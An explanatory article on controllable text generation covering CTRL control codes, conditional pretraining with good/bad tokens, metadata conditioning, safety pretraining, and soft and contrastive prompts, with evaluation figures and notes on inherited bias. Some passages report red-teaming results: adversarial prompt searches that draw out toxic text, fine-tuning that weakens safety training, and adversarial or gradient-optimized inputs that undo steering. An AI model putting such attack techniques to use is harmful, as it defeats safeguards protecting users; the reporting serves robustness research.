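# Controllable text generation by prompts, conditional language models and classifier guidance, and how each can inherit bias

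## What controlling generated text means

Controllable text generation is the task of making a language model produce text with a chosen property, such as a positive tone, a given topic or the absence of insults. Researchers call the property an *attribute* and the model being controlled the *base model*. The field arose because models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 could write fluent paragraphs by 2019, but users had little influence over what kind of paragraph came out.

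Controlled text must meet the control condition while staying fluent, helpful and diverse, according to *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024). One of the survey's examples of failure is a reply to a gardener, "Tomatoes need sun water good grow," which is on topic but not fluent.

### How a language model writes

A language model assigns probabilities to texts. It treats a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. A program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This is autoregressive generation, and it makes the probability of a whole text $x$ of $n$ tokens a product:

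$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th. Training adjusts the model's weights so that this product is high for the texts in the training corpus.

A language model usually chooses each token partly by chance. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of Australia?" A well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Sydney, Melbourne and other cities, so a random draw will sometimes produce a wrong answer. Temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, offers a form of control, but not over tone or topic.

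Whether a paragraph is friendly depends on the whole paragraph, but a language model outputs probabilities for only one token at a time. The text it generates reflects its training data, and Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) point out in *GeDi* that large training sets come from the web, with its toxicity and hate. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) tested GPT-2 without any added control. When they gave it neutral openings such as "The issue focused", annotators judged 11.1% of the continuations to be on the intended topic. When the openings named an ethnic or religious group, between 8% and 12% of the continuations were toxic, depending on the group.

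The opening text matters because every later token depends on it. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, note that putting "Barack" in the context makes "Obama" much more probable. A user can therefore influence the output by choosing the first words. Keskar and colleagues (2019) thought this guided the output only roughly, and they wanted more explicit control.

### Control as a conditional distribution

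What they wanted was to sample from $p(x\mid a)$, the distribution of texts given that the text has attribute $a$, in place of $p(x)$. The two are related by Bayes' rule. The probability that the model produces $x$ and that $x$ has the attribute can be written in two ways:

$$p(x\mid a)\,p(a)=p(x,a)=p(x)\,p(a\mid x)$$

Dividing by $p(a)$ isolates the wanted distribution. Since $p(a)$ is the same number for every text, it only rescales the result, which leaves

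$$p(x\mid a)\propto p(x)\,p(a\mid x)$$

The first factor is the base model, which keeps the text fluent. The second is the probability that a given text has the attribute, which an *attribute classifier* estimates.

Suppose the opening is "The soup was", the attribute is positive sentiment, and only three continuations are possible. (The numbers are invented.)

| Continuation | Base probability $p(x)$ | Classifier score $p(a\mid x)$ | Product | Rescaled to sum to 1 |
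|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold when it came | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| served with bread | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| the best I have eaten | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The products add up to 0.38, and dividing each by 0.38 gives the last column. Control in this sense adjusts the base model's probabilities without replacing them. The compliment goes from least likely to most likely, and the neutral remark also becomes more likely. The complaint falls from one half to about one in eight, but it does not disappear, because the classifier gave it a 10% chance of being positive.

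The 0.38 is also $p(a)$, the probability that an uncontrolled text has the attribute. This sum is easy to compute for three continuations, but Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* that it is intractable in general. For example, CTRL, the model of Keskar and colleagues, has a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{107}$ different texts of twenty tokens.

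Practical methods therefore apply the rule one token at a time. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, write this version as

$$p(x_i\mid x_{<i},a)\propto p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\,p(a\mid x_{1:i})$$

This change makes the classifier's task harder, because it has to estimate from only the first $i$ tokens whether the *finished* text will have the attribute. After "The soup was not", the text could still turn out either with or without it. If the estimate is poor, generation can reach a point where no good ending is available. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) calls this defect myopic sampling.

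### Three families of methods

The formula gives a convenient way to tell the methods apart, and Dathathri and colleagues use it for much the same purpose.

A *conditional language model* learns the left-hand side, $p(x\mid a)$, directly. In CTRL, the standard example, each training text begins with a control code, a short label such as "Reviews" or "Horror". To generate text, the user supplies the code for the kind they want.

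*Guided decoding* keeps an existing model for $p(x)$, estimates $p(a\mid x)$ separately, and combines the two during generation. PPLM (Dathathri et al.) does this by changing the base model's internal activations, and GeDi does it by reweighting the next-token probabilities.

Prompting computes neither side. The user adds text to the context and relies on the model's existing associations between, say, the words "a glowing review" and glowing reviews. A simplified model in *Steerable by Design* (2026) shows how this can work. Imagine a corpus that mixes sources $f$, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. A model trained on it has to infer the source from the context, so its prediction is an average:

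$$p(x_i\mid x_{<i})=\sum_f p(x_i\mid x_{<i},f)\,p(f\mid x_{<i})$$

A written prompt acts on the last factor by making the text seem more likely to be of a particular kind. Anything else in the context does the same, so a few Reddit-like sentences could make the model write like Reddit even if the user doesn't want that. A conditional model gets $f$ as an input, so it doesn't have to infer it.

A prompt can also be a *soft prompt*, a short sequence of learned vectors that takes the place of words at the input while the model's weights stay fixed. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, calculate that a soft prompt five tokens long needs 20,480 trained numbers per task, compared with 11 billion for a separately tuned copy of their largest model.

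The families differ in what it takes to add a new attribute. A conditional model's codes are fixed in advance, and adding one means training a large model further. Guided decoding slows generation but needs only a new classifier, which in PPLM can have about a thousand parameters. A written prompt needs no training.

These categories overlap somewhat. GeDi's second model is a conditional language model used as a classifier. Yang and Klein also count a model fine-tuned for a single attribute as a conditional model, even if no one enters a control code. Lorandi and Belz (2023), in *How to Control Sentiment in Text Generation*, instead sort methods by how they implement the control, and put systems like GeDi in a separate "hybrid" class.

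### Filtering and hard constraints

The simplest way to use a classifier is to generate text as usual and discard unwanted outputs. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) test such a filter in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. It draws ten texts from the base model and returns the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

In principle, a filter can be exact. If a program keeps each draft with probability $p(a\mid x)$, the drafts it keeps follow $p(x\mid a)$. However, the program must generate an average of $1/p(a)$ drafts for each one it keeps. That is about 2.6 for the soup, and ten thousand for an attribute that appears in one text out of ten thousand.

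Filtering can only choose among texts that the base model generates. When Dathathri and colleagues drew several GPT-2 samples and picked the best, the share with the requested sentiment rose from 19.3% to 41.5%, but the share on the requested topic rose only from 11.1% to 15.8%. They attribute the larger gain for sentiment to how often GPT-2 produces, for instance, negative sentences without being steered. Xu and colleagues found the same limit with toxic prompts, which GPT-2 rarely continues in a nontoxic way.

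Hard format constraints, such as requiring valid program code, fit the same formula, with $p(a\mid x)$ replaced by a function that is either 0 or 1, as in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026). They differ in that a program can often check them on the unfinished text and exclude every next token that would break them. Yang and Klein call such attributes "prefix-checkable" and observe that topic and formality are not. Whether a letter will be formal can't be determined by a rule at each token, so it has to be estimated, and the estimate can be wrong.

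Sentence structure falls somewhere in between. Xefteri and colleagues asked for sentences that match a given grammatical tree, and in one of them GPT-4 added an adjective that the tree did not include. Guiding sampling with a syntactic tagger raised the much smaller GPT-2 large's score for matching the tree from 12.31 to 93.69 out of 100.

### Where the meaning of the attribute comes from

A method has to learn what "positive" or "toxic" means from *supervision* (labels, sorted texts, demonstrations or preferences), because Bayes' rule does not define these attributes.

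In a conditional language model, supervision comes from the codes attached to the training texts, which in CTRL mostly record where each text came from. In guided decoding, it comes from the labelled texts used to train the classifier or second model, or from a hand-picked word list. For a soft prompt, it comes from the labelled examples used to train the prompt. For a written prompt, it comes from any examples the prompt contains and from the data that gave the base model its associations and trained it to follow instructions.

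Human judgements about text enter each family of methods at some point, along with any mistakes in those judgements. Xu and colleagues argue from this that all three families can inherit bias.

### What evaluations measure

*Control effectiveness* is the share of outputs judged to have the requested attribute, and it depends heavily on the judge. For uncontrolled GPT-2 text, Dathathri and colleagues' annotators found the requested sentiment in 19.3% of samples, while an automatic classifier found it in 52.2%. A likely reason is that the annotators could answer "neither", while a classifier with only two labels would find the requested sentiment about half the time by chance, even with no control.

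Classifiers also make plain errors. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) tested three sentiment classifiers on reviews with known labels and found accuracies from 85.7% to 95.2%, so they average the three classifiers' results.

Fluency is harder to pin down, and most studies fall back on *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under some language model $M$:

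$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_M(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 40 means that $M$'s predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens. Lower is supposed to be better, but good text can also be improbable. Yang and Klein scored the closing lines of Shakespeare's sonnets and got an average perplexity of 333.8, against 44.3 for GPT-2's attempts at the same lines. Lorandi and Belz prefer a variant called SLOR, which corrects for how rare individual words are.

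Perplexity has a second use, which is easy to confuse with this one. Xu and colleagues compute the perplexity of human-written text, rather than generated text, under the *controlled* model. A rise means that control has made the model worse at predicting that kind of language.

*Diversity* is how much the outputs vary. It matters because a system that answered every request for positive text with "This is great" would have excellent control effectiveness but be useless. The common measure is Distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in the outputs divided by the total number of such sequences.

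### The same routes in current models

The best-known methods in this field date from 2019 to 2021 and ran on models that are tiny by today's standards, but the same approaches are still in use. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) attaches information such as web addresses to training documents, a technique it traces back to CTRL's control codes. *Steerable by Design* replaces a fixed list of codes with a large vocabulary of features extracted from a neural network.

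Guided decoding is now mostly called inference-time alignment. A reward model, trained to score how well an answer fits human preferences, has taken the place of the attribute classifier. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several systems that use such scores to steer a model token by token. Gradient-based guidance has also returned. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses a reward model's gradients to insert a few extra tokens that steer a frozen model's output.

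Prompting is the first method most users try, and it has changed the most because developers now train models to follow instructions. However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) notes that written instructions alone often give ambiguous or inconsistent results, and presents training on metadata as a complement.

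## Models trained on control codes

Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce built CTRL, the standard conditional language model. With 1.63 billion parameters, it was the largest publicly released language model when it came out in 2019. Its 140 GB of training text included Wikipedia in four languages, old books from Project Gutenberg, news, Amazon reviews, a large collection of web pages and posts from 45 Reddit forums.

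### How CTRL learns its codes

Keskar and colleagues gave each source a control code, such as "Wikipedia", "Books" or "Reviews". The Reddit forums got their own codes, so r/nosleep, where people post scary stories, became "Horror". They then cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens, each from a single source, and put the source's code at the front of every sequence, so even a passage from the middle of a novel begins with "Books".

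The training task is ordinary next-token prediction, except that the model also sees the code $c$. For each sequence, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Nothing in this loss forces the model to use the code. It learns to do so because the code makes the next token easier to predict, especially near the start of a text, where there is little else to go on. An ordinary model has no information at all when it predicts the first token. CTRL has the code, so it can write a review or a horror story without any opening words from the user.

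Some sources have secondary codes, which appear in the text only where they apply. Reviews contain "Rating:" and a number from 1.0 to 5.0, Reddit posts contain "Title:" or "Text:", and each web page starts with its address. Nobody labelled the 140 GB of text by hand for tone or topic. Only the ratings record an opinion, which is the customer's view of a product.

### Control by source, rating and web address

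The same opening can lead to very different texts depending on the control code. After "A knife", the code "Horror" produced a scene with a scream and a weeping spider, while "Reviews" produced "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well." After "My neighbor is", "Relationships" produced a complaint about people who had started acting like jerks, and "Legal" produced text about a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool.

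Adding a rating to the control code narrows the output further. Given "Reviews" and a rating of 5.0, CTRL generated a review praising a hair product that left curls soft but not greasy. With a rating of 1.0, it generated a complaint about a flimsy case with a screen protector that didn't fit.

Web addresses are the most flexible codes, because users can make up new ones. Keskar and colleagues invented a CNN address ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm" and changed only the year. For 2007 the model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair, for 2014 about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and for 2018 about Donald Trump and Theresa May. The invented date for the 2007 article was September 20, by which time Gordon Brown had replaced Blair. The code made names from roughly the right period more likely, but it did not ensure that the article was accurate.

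Other parts of the web address also affect the output. With "star-spotted" in the address, a CNN link produced a story about astronomy, while an entertainment site's link produced one about the actor Winona Ryder.

Codes can sometimes be combined in ways absent from the training data. When Keskar and colleagues prompted CTRL with the "Politics" code and a French title, it continued in French with a post about American immigration policy, although they had found no French examples under that code.

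All of this evidence consists of selected outputs. Keskar and colleagues did not measure how often a code produces the intended kind of text, so CTRL's scores come from later comparisons with other methods.

### Running the model in reverse

A model that gives the probability of a text under each code can also be used to ask which code best fits a text. Keskar and colleagues call this source attribution. By Bayes' rule,

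$$p_\theta(c\mid x)\propto p_\theta(x\mid c)\,p(c)$$

The program computes the probability of the text under each source's control code, multiplies it by the prior $p(c)$, and ranks the sources by the result. Keskar and colleagues used a uniform prior, so the ranking depends only on how probable the text is under each code. They found that a prior equal to each source's share of the training data favoured the big sources too heavily.

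Many of the results are sensible. A sentence calling carbs the enemy of anyone who wants to get lean went to r/fitness, r/loseit and r/keto, and the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet went to Project Gutenberg. But the method is fragile, as four of their queries about global warming show:

| "Global warming is ..." | Top three sources with a full stop | Top three sources without one |
|---|---|---|
| "a lie" | r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy, r/science | r/eli5, r/science, r/unpopularopinion |
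| "a real phenomenon" | OpenWebText, r/changemyview, r/science | r/eli5, r/science, r/changemyview |

The forum r/eli5 is for simple explanations, and OpenWebText is the collection of web pages. Removing the full stop takes r/conspiracy off the list for the first claim and gives two opposite claims the same top two sources. One plausible reason is that the model scores a string of tokens, and a claim without a full stop looks like a post's title or the first half of a longer sentence.

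A high rank also does not mean that a community agrees with the text, since people may well quote a sentence in order to attack it. CTRL attributed "I don't think women should be allowed to vote" to r/christianity, r/atheism and r/unpopularopinion. Keskar and colleagues note that competing claims often appear in the same places. They warn that CTRL contains the cultural associations of its sources but no information about whether any of them is "good or bad, right or wrong, true or false".

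This warning applies to generation as much as to attribution, because both use the same probabilities. If a source ranks high for a sentence, that source's code makes the model more likely to write the sentence than most other codes would.

### What source codes cannot do

The first limit is the fixed list of codes. In *Topical Language Generation using Transformers*, Zandie and Mahoor (2021) object that building a dataset with control codes and training on it takes a lot of effort, and that the resulting model is still restricted to the codes in the data. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, takes less effort but has the same restriction.

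In *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) added new codes to CTRL, such as "Nuclear Energy CON cancer", so that it would write arguments on a given topic, for a given side, about a given aspect. No website sorts its text that way, so they gathered documents on eight topics and used classifiers to label the sentences. Fine-tuning CTRL on 1.6 million of these sentences took about five days on one graphics processor.

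The classifier that labeled arguments as for or against scored 0.77 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Some training sentences must therefore have carried the wrong side's code, and the loss treats wrong and right codes the same way. Unlike codes that record where a text was published, these codes depend on a model's prediction of what the text means.

A second limit is that a code brings in everything typical of its source. "Reviews" with a rating of 5.0 produces positive text, but the text is about a product and reads like an Amazon review. Someone who wants a cheerful paragraph about a lake has no code for cheerfulness alone. When other researchers tested CTRL on sentiment, its output drifted towards Amazon reviews.

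The name of a control code can obscure where its training text came from. CTRL's "Feminism" code stands for a single forum, r/twoxchromosome, and "Alone" stands for r/childfree, a forum for people who don't want children, many of whom presumably don't consider themselves alone. The researchers chose these names, but the model learned what to write for each code from the forum's posts.

The third limit, which matters most for detoxification, is that no particular source corresponds to "not toxic", since nearly every website contains both harmless text and insults. CTRL's full list of codes has none for toxicity or its absence. A user could choose "Wikipedia" as the politest source available, but the output would be an encyclopedia article. Creating a code for toxicity itself requires a person or a program to judge which texts are toxic.

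### Codes for good and bad text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used automatic scorers to label training text. They split documents into sentences, or into lines for program code, and scored each one. They put a token meaning "good" before each sentence or line whose score reached a threshold, and a token meaning "bad" before the rest. They call this conditional training. To generate text, the user starts with the "good" token.

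Korbak and colleagues keep bad text in the training data instead of deleting it, because the model can still learn grammar and facts from an offensive sentence. The token in front marks the sentence as one not to imitate. They also found that labelling each sentence worked substantially better than labelling whole documents.

They tried this with three attributes, each with its own scorer:

- For toxicity, the scorer was Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments that people had labelled.
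- For personal information, it was Scrubadub, which looks for patterns such as phone numbers and uses a trained model to find names.
- For tidy Python code, it was pycodestyle, which checks code against a published style guide.

The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text. Their samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. Conditional training also roughly matched ordinary training on language benchmarks, though it did worse on writing working programs. Filtering out bad documents was competitive with conditional training and did better on code style. But for personal information and code, filtering moved the model's output further from that of GPT-3, which the study used to measure general ability.

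Conditional training worked better the earlier it began. For personal information, a model trained this way throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for one that got the tokens only in the second half of training and 0.0023 for one that got them only in the last tenth. The models were still vulnerable to deliberate attack: over ten rounds in which another model searched for prompts that would bring out bad text, the scores kept rising with no clear plateau.

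The toxicity result is limited because Detoxify both assigned the tokens and scored the output. If it wrongly scores some harmless way of speaking as toxic, those sentences get the "bad" token, and the model learns to avoid them when it starts from "good". The output would then get a lower toxicity score because those sentences were missing. The thirteenfold drop shows that the model learned Detoxify's scoring very well, but not whether that scoring was accurate.

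Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), suggests that some of the model's apparent loss of ability may arise because it was trained with a special token before each sentence, and ordinary text has none. In the toxicity and personal-information tests, the program had to set the probability of both tokens to zero during generation so that the model would not insert them into its output.

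### Web addresses as a training aid

By 2025, several groups had returned to the kind of label CTRL originally used, mainly because it seemed to make training more efficient. Training with information such as a document's web address or topic is now called metadata conditioning.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* puts the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training and omits it for the last 10%, so that the model also learns to handle plain text. A model trained with the names throughout averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. Omitting the names in the final stage raised the average to 56.7. The conditioned model, which has 1.6 billion parameters, reached that score with 160 billion training tokens, while an ordinary model of the same size needed 240 billion.

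The addresses still worked as control codes afterwards. Putting the address of the trivia site factmonster.com before the questions raised accuracy on a commonsense test from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Starting from Wikipedia's address cut toxicity several-fold, as scored by Detoxify. However, this workaround of picking a polite source also prompts the model to imitate Wikipedia in other ways.

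The researchers also replaced each address with a random string and got the same benchmark average of 56.7, so marking which documents belong together seems to be enough for efficient learning. Steering with an invented address, however, depends on readable names, because a user who can guess what "factquizmaster.com" would be like has no way to guess the same about "7dsjuj3a-olp0".

Other teams only partly confirmed the gain. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters and could not reproduce the benefit of the two-stage recipe. When they instead mixed documents with and without web addresses throughout training, 60 billion tokens of training matched standard training on 100 billion, but only on tests where the prompt included five worked examples. Tags for quality or for topic and format did not speed up training. Classifiers had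 assigned those tags, and the quality classifier had learned from scores produced by the language model Llama 3.

For control, the order was reversed, and topic tags did best. But simply supplying a tag changed little. On history prompts, the average rating from GPT-4o, which served as judge, went from 5.35 to 5.23 out of 10 when the model got the tag "History" and a format. The improvement came when Fan and colleagues exaggerated the tag's effect, by sampling from

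$$p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\left(\frac{p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)}{p(x_i\mid x_{<i})}\right)^{\gamma}$$

after rescaling. The fraction is above 1 for tokens that the code makes more likely. Setting $\gamma=0$ ignores the code, $\gamma=1$ gives the ordinary conditional model, and a higher value pushes further in the same direction. At $\gamma=1.5$ the history rating rose to 7.15. (Methods that use a small class-conditional model to guide a larger one rely on a similar comparison.)

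Increasing the control strength $\gamma$ makes the tag's effect clearer. Given a tag for a fashion and beauty blog and the prompt "Julius Caesar was assassinated because", the model gave the reason as "his taste in makeup" at $\gamma=2$ and said that he wore too much jewelry at $\gamma=4$. Both reasons are false, but the outputs are excellent by the usual measure of control effectiveness.

A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), traces the missing speed-up to coarse labels. Quality scores rounded to three levels gave no benefit, but scores with thirty levels matched the gain from addresses. Detailed topic labels that a Llama model wrote freely for each document also helped, but less. Combining addresses with fine quality scores helped early in training, but the advantage later disappeared.

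Metadata conditioning has since reached large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 11 billion parameters for each token and was trained with a readable line before every text, giving its content type, language, domain and source. The stated aim is efficient learning, with no mention of control. *MAPLE* (2026) tags news articles with their country and continent, taken from the news collection's own records. It compares models trained with and without these tags, and separately varies whether the tags are present when the models are used. This separates the benefit of training with the tags from the benefit of supplying them at the time of use.

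### Tagging harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) followed the other line of work, in which a tag expresses a judgement. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text with a warning token inserted at 5% of the positions in each passage judged unsafe, and never in safe text.

The user doesn't supply the warning token. During generation, the program keeps several candidate continuations and calculates how likely the warning token is to come next in each. It discards the half with the highest probability, then chooses among the rest by ordinary likelihood. The model has in effect learned its own classifier for harmful text, so the method combines a conditional language model with guided decoding.

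Maini and colleagues measured how often the model complied with harmful requests after further training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The rate was 38.8% for a model trained on raw web text. It fell to 20.0% when they rewrote harmful passages in an educational style and added examples of refusals and moral lessons, and to about 8% when they also added the warning token. When they added the token only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%, which agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that labels work better when introduced early in training. A model trained on only the safest text complied more often than the one trained on raw web text, at 43.8%.

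Models made the safety judgements at every stage. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for safety, and the researchers used these scores to train one classifier and check another. They gave each text the higher of the two classifiers' scores because they preferred false alarms to missed harm. One passage they chose to rewrite is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption records racist violence without endorsing it, but a model that scores text by its subject can easily group it with actual abuse.

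### Tags that nobody chose in advance

Korbak and colleagues' model has two codes and CTRL has several dozen, not counting web addresses. Both teams had to decide before training what users would want to control. *Steerable by Design* calls this "pre-committing" and tries to avoid it with a vocabulary of 844 tags. The tags came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the internal activity of another model, in this case Google's Gemma 3, into separate features, many of which match a recognisable theme. GPT-5.6 Luna judged which features were clear enough to keep.

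The other change is that the new model, Mancelle-3B, processes its tags in a separate encoder, which the text cannot alter. In CTRL, the code is one token in the same sequence as the text, so a long passage that suggests a different code can compete with it. Each stretch of Mancelle-3B's training text has its own tags, including some for features that are absent, so the model also learns what to leave out.

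The researchers then tried to undo the control by adding adversarial text to the user's request. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its score for expressing the requested concept, while Qwen2.5-3B, steered by a written prompt, kept 26%. An older model of similar size, fine-tuned to follow steering instructions in its prompt, came much closer to Mancelle-3B and kept 85%. When the attacker could use the model's gradients to optimise the added input, Mancelle-3B kept 81% and the fine-tuned models kept between 33% and 42%.

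CTRL's codes needed no extra labelling, since every text already had a source. But tagging enough fresh text to train Mancelle-3B without repetition would have taken about half as much computing power as the training itself. The researchers instead reused a smaller dataset nearly ten times, and they attribute the model's slightly lower benchmark scores to this repetition. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 35.0%, compared with 38.6% for the older model.

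## Written and learned prompts

Unlike control codes, prompts do not change the base model's weights. They can be written or learned. A written prompt is ordinary language, such as "Write a friendly reply". A learned prompt, called a soft prompt, consists of vectors that people can't read. It resembles a control code more than a written prompt, because it is trained on example texts and works only for the attribute those texts illustrate.

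### How a soft prompt learns

A language model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, before doing anything else with it. A written prompt can use only the vectors that belong to words in the vocabulary. A soft prompt drops this restriction. Training places some adjustable vectors $P$ in front of the text and searches for the values that give

$$\max_{P}\;\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{i}\log p_\phi(y_i\mid P,x,y_{<i})$$

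$\phi$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ is an input such as a few opening words, and $y$ is the example text that should follow. Ordinary fine-tuning has the same objective but changes $\phi$, which stays frozen here. For each example, the program computes the probability the model assigns to $y$, calculates which small change to $P$ would increase it, and makes that change.

Li and Liang turned to this approach partly because written instructions did not work on most of the models they tried. They wanted the models to turn tables of facts, such as "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop", into sentences. Given instructions in plain words, GPT-3 succeeded, but GPT-2 and BART failed.

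Prefix-tuning adds a prefix of trained vectors at every layer of the network. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for each position. At the prefix positions, the program instead reads each layer's vectors from a trained table. The model uses these vectors to process later tokens, as if they came from earlier words. For a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, the table held about 250,000 numbers, less than 0.1% of the model's parameter count.

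Training the table directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated it from a smaller table through an extra network, which they discarded after training. Starting from the vectors of real words also helped when examples were scarce. Words related to the task worked best, but even unrelated words such as "elephant" worked better than random numbers.

Prompt tuning, the method of Lester and colleagues, is simpler because it trains vectors only at the input, and the frozen model computes everything above them. The number of trained values is the prompt's length times the size of one word vector. Their default prompt has 100 tokens, and word vectors in their largest model have 4,096 values, so a default prompt for that model has about 410,000 trained values.

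Li and Liang had tried this simpler version and found it weak. In a restaurant-description task, training only the input vectors lowered their score for overlap with human-written descriptions from 69.7 to 62.2. Model size seems to explain much of the disagreement. When Lester and colleagues tested Google's T5 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning did worse than full fine-tuning on the small models but matched it at 11 billion parameters. The largest model did well even with a one-token prompt, while most of the smaller ones needed longer prompts.

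Most SuperGLUE tasks, however, require a short answer from a fixed set, while Li and Liang's models had to write sentences. The SuperGLUE result therefore doesn't show that input vectors are enough to control tone or style.

Lester and colleagues also tried to interpret their learned prompts by finding the vocabulary words closest to each vector. The words formed sensible clusters, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but no readable instruction. After training on a set of yes-or-no questions, many of the vectors lay close to "science", "technology" and "engineering". About 20% of those questions were about nature or science, so the prompt had probably picked up their subject matter along with the task. This is a serious problem for attribute control, because a prompt trained to produce one attribute could also pick up the topics of its training examples.

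### Soft prompts for a chosen attribute

Training a prompt for positive sentiment on a set of positive texts can also tie it to their topic, because the objective rewards whatever makes those texts more probable. In *DisCup*, Zhang and Song (2022) trained soft prompts on film reviews and then gave the model openings from general web pages. Film-related words from the training data appeared in 69.6% of the positive outputs and 56.6% of the negative ones. CTRL's "Reviews" code has the same defect, since it brings in product talk along with the praise.

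Lester and colleagues had argued that soft prompts should be fairly resistant to this, because so few trained numbers leave little room to memorise accidental features of the data. They trained on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on questions from other sources. Prompt tuning scored 66.8 on textbook questions, against 54.3 for full fine-tuning, but was slightly behind on questions about films, at 67.7 against 68.9. The two findings are compatible, because a soft prompt may absorb too much of its training data even if it absorbs less than a retrained model does.

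#### Contrastive prefixes

A prefix trained only on harmless comments gets no information about what an insult looks like. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, therefore trained the prefixes for opposed attributes together. For a text $x$ with the label $y$, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\omega_1\log p(x\mid y)-\omega_2\log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')}$$

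where $p(x\mid y)$ is the probability of the text when the prefix for $y$ comes first. The first term is the ordinary objective. The fraction in the second term is the calculation that CTRL uses to guess a text's source, here turned into a training signal. Given a toxic comment, training makes it more probable under the "toxic" prefix and less probable under the "non-toxic" one. Qian and colleagues set the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. To generate text, the user needs only the prefix for the desired attribute.

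The second term matters most for detoxification. Qian and colleagues generated 20 continuations for each of 203 openings that tend to draw toxic text from language models. Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity scorer, rated toxicity at 57.4% for plain GPT-2, 51.7% with an ordinary prefix and 21.7% with a contrastive one. The researchers explain that avoiding toxicity means not writing certain words in certain contexts, which a prefix can't learn from good examples alone. Perplexity rose from 37 to 85 with the contrastive prefix, but it was already 79 with the ordinary one, so the contrast accounts for little of the increase.

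The gains on other attributes varied. With 14 possible topics, the share of outputs on the requested topic rose from 56.5% to 90.3%. For negative sentiment, the success rate rose from 65.1% to 79.9%. A later comparison in *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023) found smaller improvements, from 71.9% to 78.7% for sentiment and from 84.8% to 85.8% for topic.

Qian and colleagues also tried training prefixes without labels. A second network sorts the training texts into two groups during training, and the researchers check afterwards what each prefix does. This method cut toxicity to 17.6%, though perplexity reached 100. On sentiment, the "negative" prefix produced negative text 40.7% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-2 with no control at all. The researchers suspect that the network had sorted the reviews by something other than sentiment. Without labels, nothing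 ensures that the two groups match the distinction the researcher wants.

#### Training a prompt against a classifier

Zhang and Song's own method, DisCup, gets rid of the film talk by changing what the prompt learns to predict. Training goes through three steps at each position in a text:

1. The frozen base model lists its most probable next tokens, 70 of them in the sentiment tests.
2. An attribute classifier scores the text so far with each candidate added.
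3. The program adjusts the prompt to make high-scoring candidates more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

The loss for one position is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{c}s_c\log p(c\mid P,x_{<t})-\sum_{c}s'_c\log\bigl(1-p(c\mid P,x_{<t})\bigr)$$

where $c$ runs over the candidates. The weight $s_c$ is large for candidates that the classifier likes, and $s'_c$ is large for those it dislikes. After "The soup was", the list might contain "delicious", "served" and "cold". A prompt for positive sentiment would learn to promote the first and suppress the last. The next word of the training text is never the target, so a film review's vocabulary has little chance of getting in.

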